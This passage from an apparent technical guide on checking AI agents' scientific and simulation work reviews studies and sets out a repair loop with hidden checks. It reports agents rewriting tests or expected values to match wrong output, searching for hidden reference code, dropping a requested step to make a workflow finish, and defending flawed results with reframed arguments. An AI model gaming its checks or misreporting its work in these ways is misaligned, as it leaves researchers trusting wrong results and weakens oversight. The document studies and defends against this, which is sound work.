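| Programs with a seeded fault | 7 of 7 caught |
| The starting programs, all known to be wrong | 1 of 7 flagged |

The first result is weak evidence about false alarms, because checks were selected only if they passed on those programs. The second is a fairer test but covers only four programs. The perfect score on seeded faults is also weaker evidence than it looks. The team designed each fault to violate a relation that one of the checks tests, so catching it shows only that the check's code works.

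Only the last row covers errors that a model made on its own, and the checks missed six of those seven. If the pipeline had relied on these checks alone, it would have accepted the six wrong programs without requesting any repairs. The checks for the first eight tasks did little better, flagging two of the eight starting programs.

A builder who tested these checks only with seeded faults would have approved them. A collection of the agent's own past failures is worth keeping so that every new check can be run on those too. The collection will be small at first, but seven programs were enough to expose the problem here.

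### When agents test their own work

Many agents write their own tests, but their programs can still be wrong. In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues reported results for six models on 17 finite-element tasks, including metal plasticity, plate bending and vibration. Each model ran every task five times in each of two agent systems, for a total of 1,020 runs. Of these, 94 ended without a program to grade. The other 926 runs produced 249 programs (27%) that failed the benchmark's independent tests, although the agents had checked every one of them in some way.

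Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures into six categories. A run can belong to several.

| Weakness in the agent's own testing | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 182 (73.1%) | Tested a 3D solver only on a unit cube; it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Only general consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | Took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid motion as proof |
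| Test and program share an error | 71 (28.5%) | Misread a material parameter the same way in both |
| Changed the test or its reading of the result | 30 (12.0%) | Replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the wrong output |
| Changed the program after testing | 15 (6.0%) | Edited the plastic-strain formula, which then gave negative accumulated strain |
| Test too lenient to fail | 11 (4.4%) | Allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so zero would pass |

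Three language models assigned the categories, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed, so the counts are approximate. The study did not categorise the successful runs, many of which may have had equally narrow tests, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of an error.

Many of the physics checks described earlier are also general consistency checks, and the agents mistakenly treated passing such checks as proof that a result was correct. For example, a stiffness matrix can pass a symmetry check with the same wrong values on both sides of the diagonal.

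The 30 cases of changed tests are more troubling, because the agent had found evidence of the error and then explained it away. Kimi K3 changed tests in 10 of its 37 failed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its 26. The checks should be kept where the agent can't edit them. The agent can still misread a failure as harmless, so code should decide whether the result passes.

Late changes that were never tested are the easiest weakness to fix. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from a system that accepted a program if the agent's last code run finished without an error, no matter what that run had tested. Comparing the hash of the submitted file with that of the tested file would have caught them.

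Hamdi and colleagues then tried giving the testing to a second agent. This tester read the specification and could run the program, but could not see its source code or the first agent's conversation. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and only it could approve the program. The first agent received written feedback with the names of the failed tests, but never saw the test files.

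On one task, the first version of the program matched an exact solution to within about $10^{-11}$ but failed 7 of the tester's 15 tests. The first agent corrected one calculation, which left four failures. The tester then added a test in which the whole boundary shifts by the same amount, so every interior point should shift by that amount too. The program failed this test because of an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

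With GPT-6 Astra writing programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them, 79 of 85 programs (92.9%) were correct. When each model wrote programs alone, in a single pass without running them, Astra got 82.4% right and Fable 87.1%. The study did not run either model alone in a loop, so the gain may come partly from running and revising the code. The tester still approved six wrong programs, and ten when the models swapped roles.

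### How self-debugging can hide errors

The most common repair loop uses no physics. The agent reads the error message when a program crashes, then tries again. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, measured how this affects the results.

Six language models attempted each of seven analyses of river and land data from a climate model four times. In one condition they wrote their own Python, and in the other they chose from 24 prepared modules, which handled units, averaging and area weighting, and supplied the settings. When a run crashed, the model had up to three rounds to debug it. Zhou and colleagues identified silent errors, which they call "silent failures", by comparing each run's numbers with a reference.

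| Outcome, of 168 runs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after debugging | Modules, first attempt | Modules, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

With free-form code, debugging removed more than half the crashes but raised silent failures from 16% to 39% of runs. Of the 61 runs that debugging stopped from crashing, six became correct and 39 became silent failures. So 39 of the 45 that looked right (87%) were wrong.

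The loop could respond only to errors that stop a program, such as a mismatch between calendar types, and not to errors such as a missing area weight. One GPT-5 script didn't account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean, which shifted the averages by 1–2%, but it still produced a polished figure. Once debugging had removed the crashes, nothing revealed errors like this. Stronger models made them too, and the three most capable produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures.

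A second model would often have missed the same errors. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes. This smooths out the extremes, but agreement between those models would have looked like confirmation of their results.

The prepared modules prevented most of these errors because the models no longer made the choices that caused them. All eight silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini, mostly because it wrote `[1985, 1989]` for a five-year period and so loaded only two years. Comparing the settings with the specification would catch this mistake. Debugging introduced one new fault. In three runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a water-balance workflow to finish by dropping the step that subtracts runoff. A repair can remove part of what was requested, so the plan checks need to run again after each repair.

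The gap between the two conditions is probably exaggerated. A correct result had to match the reference exactly, and the reference came from a hand-written workflow that apparently used the same modules. A script that used a different but defensible interpolation method would therefore count as a silent failure, while a result affected by a bug in a module would count as correct. This matters less for the rise from 27 to 66, because both figures are for free-form code.

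### What agents do with contrary evidence

A repair loop depends on the agent using the evidence it receives. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that agents often don't. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of scientific task, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions, and classified each step of the reasoning in a sample of the runs.

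In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent at some point ignored evidence it had gathered. It never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised one because a result contradicted it in only 26%. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows such as running a simulation, where the rate was 82%. They also performed best on these tasks, so ignoring a result often does no harm, and the 82% rate doesn't measure errors.

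The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use evidence better. Hamdi and colleagues' cases of changed tests suggest that newer models still have the problem to some degree. One of the three models studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the classification, though its labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 runs.

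Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot fix this by itself. A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of agent software for only 1.5%. But they compared just two designs, both of which let the model decide what to do with a result. They did not test software that prevents the agent from continuing after a failed check.

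Agents can also reach a right-looking answer for the wrong reason. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes agents trying to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two others, the result looked right but rested on reasoning that fails when the conditions change. Running the final program under conditions the agent has not seen is a good way to find such cases.

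### A loop that these results support

The loop below hides some checks from the agent. `run_all` applies the `gate` function from the pipeline and also returns a list of the failed checks with their residuals.

```python
def repair_loop(result, spec, open_checks, hidden_checks, agent, limit=2):
    for repairs in range(limit + 1):
        outcome, failures = run_all(open_checks, result, spec)
        if outcome == "pass":
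            final, _ = run_all(hidden_checks, result, spec)
            verdict = "accept" if final == "pass" else "ask a person"
            return verdict, result, repairs
        if outcome == "could not check" or repairs == limit:
            return "ask a person", result, repairs
        reply = agent.revise(result, failures)
        if reply.disputes_check:
            return "ask a person", result, repairs
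        result = reply.result
```

The specification, both sets of checks and any reference solutions stay outside the agent's workspace. In preliminary runs, some of Hamdi and colleagues' agents went looking for the reference code, and the team had to isolate them from it. Every revision goes through all the open checks again, including the comparison with the specification, because fixing a mass balance can change an injection rate. PhysVEC's most useful corrections also came from a human-written list of requirements.

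The hidden checks should test something different from the open ones, such as a distorted mesh, a longer run or a limiting case with other parameters. If a hidden check fails, the result should go to a person. Sending the failure back to the agent would make that check open, and a later pass would be weaker evidence that the result is physically consistent.

A missing value also goes to a person in this version, although code could first try to fetch it again. The loop should not send the agent a request to correct the physics when the only problem is that a file didn't load.

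The limit of two repairs is a cautious starting point. The builder can raise it if later passes are mostly right in graded samples. For recurring calculations, it makes sense to move the error-prone steps into prepared modules, so that the agent repairs settings instead of rewriting the method.

The list of checks that accompanies the result should include the number of repairs. A reader who sees "Mass balance: pass after two repairs" knows to look at what the agent changed, and the log should contain each version so that they can.

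## Which errors the checks catch and which they miss

A passed check is weak evidence that a result is correct until someone has measured how often that check accepts wrong results. Measuring a set of checks requires three collections of results whose status is already known. These collections give three rates, which the report should list separately.

### Measuring a set of checks

| Collection | What to count | What can distort the rate |
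|---|---|---|
| Known-good results | Share rejected (false alarms) | Too few unusual cases |
| Seeded faults | Share caught | Faults chosen to suit the checks |
| Real past failures | Share caught | Many copies of one mistake; no failures that went unnoticed |

The known-good results should include odd ones, such as beryllium with its Poisson's ratio below 0.1, because those are the results that checks wrongly reject. The set should also be large. If the checks raise no false alarms on $n$ results, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), or 10% for 30 results.

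Someone who did not write the checks should choose the seeded faults, and some results should contain two. In the burner example, suppose the agent drops the carbon monoxide row and also overstates carbon dioxide by the same 0.08 mol/s. The carbon balance then closes exactly, and the oxygen balance is off by less than 2%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a similar weakness in language models checking economics papers for errors. On papers with one error each, the share of errors that the best model caught rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The share fell when a paper had several errors.

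A collection of past failures contains only those that somebody noticed, perhaps because a check flagged them. To find the others, a person has to grade a random sample of the results that passed the checks.

Ning and colleagues' checks caught a smaller share of real failures than of seeded faults, and an average catch rate of 57% would hide the size of that gap.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 results are wrong. The table compares two sets of checks. One catches 1 wrong result in 7, as Ning and colleagues' checks did on real failures. The other catches 98%, about the rate of Song and colleagues' verifier on seeded faults.

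| Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct and accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | None | 34.3 | 60 | 36% |
| 98% | None | 0.8 | 60 | 1.3% |
| 98% | 10% | 0.8 | 54 | 1.5% |

The weak checks reduce the share of wrong results only from 40% to 36%. They also make the agent look reliable, because only about 6 of its 100 results fail, compared with 39 under the strong checks. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the agent is reliable or that the checks miss most errors, and the only way to tell is to measure the share of errors the checks catch.

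The catch rate of one in seven is also very imprecise. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 58%, so the share of accepted results that are wrong could be anywhere from 22%, which is still bad, to 40%.

False alarms hardly change how strongly a pass supports a result, but when errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors caught. In the learned-range example, only about one flagged row in nine contained an error.

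### Building a graphene simulation in six stages

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a simulation that passed several sensible checks but was badly wrong. A researcher trained in electrical engineering, with no experience of fluid or reaction modelling, used language models to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the real process, methane and hydrogen flow at low pressure through a tube heated to 1,273 K. The methane breaks down on a copper foil and leaves carbon behind, while the hydrogen removes some of it.

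The researcher worked in MOOSE in April and May 2026 with two assistants, GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for the whole model in one prompt never produced a simulation that converged. The researcher then built the model in stages, with an acceptance criterion set before each one:

| Stage | What it adds | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
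| 2 | Methane transport | Methane fraction uniform when nothing reacts |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane transport in expanding gas | Mass conserved within 1%; methane uniform when nothing reacts |
| 6 | Surface reaction | Coverage between 0 and 1; methane flows balance within 0.3%; switching off the reaction restores Stage 5 |

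Coverage is the fraction of the copper that graphene covers.

These criteria are better than most agents get, but the one in Stage 3 expects the speed at the centre to be twice the average, which holds for a round tube. A flat two-dimensional model represents flow between flat plates, where the ratio is 1.5, so the criterion would reject the correct answer. Chiang and He write that all their simulations were flat, though they also mention early attempts with a round geometry.

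### Methane that disappeared without a reaction

Without guidance from the literature, both assistants left the gas density out of the methane transport equation. Flow carries methane at a rate $\rho u Y$, where $\rho$ is the density, $u$ the speed and $Y$ methane's share of the mass, but the assistants used $uY$. Heating the gas from 300 to 1,273 K reduces its density about fourfold and raises its speed by about the same factor, so $\rho u$ stays nearly constant along the tube. Without $\rho$, the equation makes methane disappear where the gas accelerates.

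In one version, the methane fraction fell from 0.002500 to 0.002483 around the foil, which is where a real reaction would consume methane. In another, it fell to 27% of its inlet value.

Running the simulation with the reaction switched off exposes the error, since methane should then be uniform. Chiang and He recommend comparing the inlet and outlet and allowing a difference of up to 0.01%. Comparing the highest and lowest values anywhere in the tube would be safer, because a dip in the middle can leave the two ends equal.

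### A run that was 200 times too fast

The worse failure came from Claude in Stage 6, even though the researcher had already supplied rules from published work. Those rules did cut the number of prompts for Stage 6 from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude.

Coverage, $\theta$, should follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{J_{\text{dep}} - J_{\text{etch}}}{\Gamma}$$

where $J_{\text{dep}}$ and $J_{\text{etch}}$ are the rates at which carbon arrives and leaves, and $\Gamma$ is the amount of carbon in a full layer. The arrival rate includes a factor such as $1-\theta$, because carbon only sticks where copper is still bare. Claude's first version omitted that factor. A later revision restored it but calculated the gas density with an inverted formula, and coverage reached 98.5% in half a second.

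The run converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost to machine precision. None of this is evidence about speed, because coverage that levels off below 1 does so at any speed, and mass also balances at any speed, as it did in the burner.

A one-line estimate would have exposed the error. The layer should take a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{\Gamma}{J_{\text{dep}}} = \frac{6.3\times10^{-5}\ \text{mol/m}^2}{6.9\times10^{-7}\ \text{mol/(m}^2\,\text{s)}} \approx 90\ \text{s}$$

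to fill, using the arrival rate in Claude's corrected model. Half a second is about 200 times too short. Chiang and He propose rejecting any run that fills more than ten times faster than $\tau$.

Counting the carbon on the foil would also have caught the error. In a flat model with the study's dimensions, a nearly full layer of graphene on the 2 cm foil contains about 13% as much carbon as enters the tube in half a second. Either the methane leaving the tube drops by that much, which would be obvious, or the carbon in the graphene has no source. A balance that counts only the carbon in the gas would miss this.

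(The cause is less certain than the symptom. The paper's main text blames the inverted density for the excessive speed, while its appendix describes that error as making the reaction rates nearly zero.)

### The agent's defence

When the researcher questioned the results, Claude defended them with the Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction rate to the rate at which the flow supplies gas. If this number is far below 1, methane barely changes near the foil. Claude gave this explanation for three successive revisions, each of which had different errors. When the researcher pressed it about the 98.5% coverage, Claude first added detail to the argument and then reframed it, reaching the same conclusion both times.

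The argument is reasonable physics, but it explains only why the methane level is flat, not why the layer filled in half a second. It is also consistent with a reaction that does nothing. GPT used it twice when errors had reduced the reaction almost to zero. In one of those cases, a test with an artificially thick foil revealed the error. An easy way to test any simulation that shows no effect is to change an input that should matter and see whether the output changes.

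Asking the agent for its opinion of its results is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat (2026) tested a different system, CMBAgent, on 18 astrophysics tasks and found that it never reported known faults in its own output without being asked.

### An inlet speed that survived 13 prompts

In Stage 3, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s. The correct value follows from the flow rate, 100.5 cm³ per minute measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, and the 2.54 cm tube:

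$$u = \frac{100.5}{60}\times\frac{101{,}325}{106.6}\times\frac{300}{273.15}\times\frac{1}{\pi(1.27)^2} \approx 345\ \text{cm/s} = 3.45\ \text{m/s}$$

Putting 1,273 K in place of 300 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT probably used the furnace temperature for gas that was still cold.

The criteria for Stages 3 and 4 compare one speed in the simulation with another, so they hold at any inlet speed, as does the mass balance. GPT's error in the inlet speed lasted 13 prompts, until Stage 6. Recalculating the speed from the flow rate, or comparing it with a specification that listed 3.45 m/s, would have caught the error immediately.

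### Two accepted models that disagree

After the corrections, Chiang and He accepted models from both assistants. The carbon arrival rate in GPT's models is $7.13\times10^{-8}$ mol/(m² s), about a tenth of the rate in Claude's, so the same layer would take about 880 seconds to fill instead of 90. Temperature also affects growth less in GPT's models, where cooling the furnace by 100 K lowers the rate constant by 42%, compared with 71% in Claude's.

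At least one of them must be wrong, yet both met the acceptance criteria. Chiang and He describe the rate constants as literature estimates not calibrated for this reactor, and the results as illustrations rather than predictions.

The study followed one researcher through one problem, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. But each of those problems has a single, verifiable answer. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that models still drift and make inconsistent choices in longer projects. A better model also doesn't improve the checks.

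### A list of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own mistakes, which experts had spotted quickly.

The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but Durrett points out that most of them got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

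A decent checker can produce a list like that. Suppose it examines 20 claims in each of 659 papers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims. Even if every claim were correct, the list would have 659 entries.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few entries about papers he knew. According to the first entry, a 2015 paper overstates how well its simulations match the observed link between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error. He also objected that the proposed correction relies on one particular calibration, which the field generally avoids. Torrey is an author on one of the papers that criticise the 2015 paper's claim, so he was not simply defending it.

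### The momentum claim

Another entry concerns *How To Model Supernovae in Simulations of Star and Galaxy Formation* (Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues, 2017), which describes a method for simulating exploding stars. An explosion pushes equally in all directions, so the pushes on the surrounding gas should cancel when added as vectors. The method divides the ejected material among neighbouring gas elements so that the pushes cancel exactly. It then strengthens each push, because a real blast wave gains momentum in a region too small for the simulation to resolve. According to the entry's title, applying this boost neighbour by neighbour breaks the exact conservation that the paper claims.

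The formula is simple enough to test by hand. Each push grows by the smaller of two factors:

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{m_b}{\Delta m_b}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_t}{p_{\text{ej}}}$$

Here $m_b$ is the mass of the gas element and $\Delta m_b$ is the ejected mass it receives. The explosion starts with momentum $p_{\text{ej}}$, and the blast wave ends with momentum $p_t$.

The claim has some basis in the algebra. If two gas elements, of 500 and 1,000 solar masses, lie on opposite sides of the star and each receives 5 solar masses of ejected material, the first factor is 10.0 for the lighter element and 14.2 for the heavier one. The pushes no longer cancel, and the remainder is 17% of their total.

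But the second factor often applies because it is the smaller one. For a typical explosion in gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, it is about 15, which is smaller than the first factor whenever an element has more than about 230 times the mass it receives. Hopkins and colleagues' simulations used elements of 250 and 7,000 solar masses and spread the ejected material over dozens of them, so most elements would be above that ratio. The pushes then all grow by the same factor and still cancel, provided that $p_t$ is the same for every neighbour. If the program calculates $p_t$ from each neighbour's own density, a tenfold difference in density changes the factor by about 40%, and the pushes no longer fully cancel.

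The algebra alone therefore can't show that this is a major error. Showing that would require simulating one explosion in uneven gas, adding up the pushes to measure the remainder, and then checking whether the remainder changes the galaxies.

Researchers who build these methods know about the difficulty. *The Importance of Subtleties in the Scaling of the 'Terminal Momentum'* (2024) explains that a method can conserve both momentum and energy only if the push depends on how the surrounding gas is already moving. In *Modeling supernova feedback in galaxy formation simulations with energy-conserving momentum injection*, Okamoto (2026) corrects the energy and accepts that this violates momentum conservation. A check with a near-zero tolerance would flag that method every time. The flag would be accurate, and it could matter, because Okamoto found that the violation hinders the formation of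 galactic disks when the pushes act over large distances. But Okamoto already knew about the violation, so the check would not reveal an overlooked mistake.

### Measuring false alarms

Torrey's answers can't give a false-alarm rate for the whole list, because he chose papers he knew. Experts could get a useful estimate, accurate to within about 14 percentage points, by grading 50 entries drawn at random. Anyone who publishes a list of errors found by a model should do this first.

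Reference answers produce false alarms too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts audit answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of the audited cases came from faulty grading, wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions. After the experts corrected or removed the faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This suggests that roughly 60% of the original failures were false alarms, although the estimate is imprecise because the two scores cover slightly different sets of questions.

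### Error types against checks

In this table, "caught" means the check flags nearly every case if the information it needs is available. "Known cases" includes limiting cases and hand estimates such as $\tau$.

| Error | Units | Ranges and relations | Balances | Known cases and refinement | Specification and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or mistaken unit | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught |
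| Number invented or recalled from memory | Invisible | Sometimes | Sometimes | Invisible | Caught |
| Row missing from a table | Invisible | Invisible | Sometimes | Invisible | Sometimes |
| Wrong but plausible input value | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Sometimes | Caught |
| Missing or wrong term in an equation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught |
| Wrong rate, used consistently | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Sometimes | Sometimes |
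| Steps or mesh too coarse | Invisible | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught | Invisible |
| Wrong crystal form | Invisible | Sometimes | Invisible | Invisible | Caught |
| Mistake in the specification | Sometimes | Sometimes | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Disordered crystal described as ordered | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Error shared by a tool and its reference | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
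| Constant never measured for this system | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

An error marked "Caught" is also caught only if the input file lists the equation's terms and refinement covers every accuracy setting. The checks in the last column are the strongest, but any mistake in the specification or the source carries over into them.

### Finding the invisible errors

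Recalculating a value from the original request catches many errors that the automated checks miss, as long as whoever does it hasn't seen the agent's number. It can also expose a mistake in the specification. The recalculation can be short, as it was for the inlet speed, which took one line.

Checking a result with a different method helps when the tool itself may be wrong. Comparing the two graphene models revealed a tenfold disagreement that their acceptance criteria had missed. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, because both models drew on the same literature. Similarly, a DFT check on a predicted band gap should preferably use a different functional from the one used for the predictor's training data.

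If nobody has measured a constant for the system, only a measurement can settle its value. Chiang and He suggest measuring the growth rate with a quartz crystal microbalance, which detects added mass through a change in a crystal's vibration. A single measurement at 1,273 K could distinguish 90 seconds from 880 seconds. Testing how growth depends on temperature would require a second measurement in a cooler furnace. To determine whether a crystal is disordered, the measurement needed is an X-ray pattern.

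An expert who knows the system can notice that something is missing. In Stage 4, GPT left the copper foil out of the simulation. Gas flowing around a foil should have two speed peaks, one on each side, and their absence revealed the error. Someone who had never seen such a flow would have had no reason to look for the peaks. Similarly, *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the science communicator Paul Sutter presented AI-generated errors in a conference talk before a colleague pointed them out.

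Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, describes checking the final answer as only part of the work. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent omitted and whether it followed the requested method.
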